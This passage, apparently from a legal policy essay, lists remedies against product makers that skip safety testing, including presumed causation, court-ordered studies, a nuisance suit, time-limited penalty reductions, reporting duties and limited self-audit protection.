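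4. If the product is already on sale and legislators will not require tests, courts or legislators should presume causation against makers that skipped a meaningful minimum.
5. If people have already been exposed and nobody knows the effects, a court-ordered study is the best way to find out. Where nobody has fallen ill and no regulator will act, a state could try Lin's nuisance suit.
6. If companies probably have bad results in their files, regulators should offer reduced penalties for a limited time.

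Reporting duties should accompany the first three remedies, because a company that must investigate, or gains by investigating, can no longer avoid reporting by staying ignorant. Protection for self-audits should come last and cover only companies that fix the problems they find.
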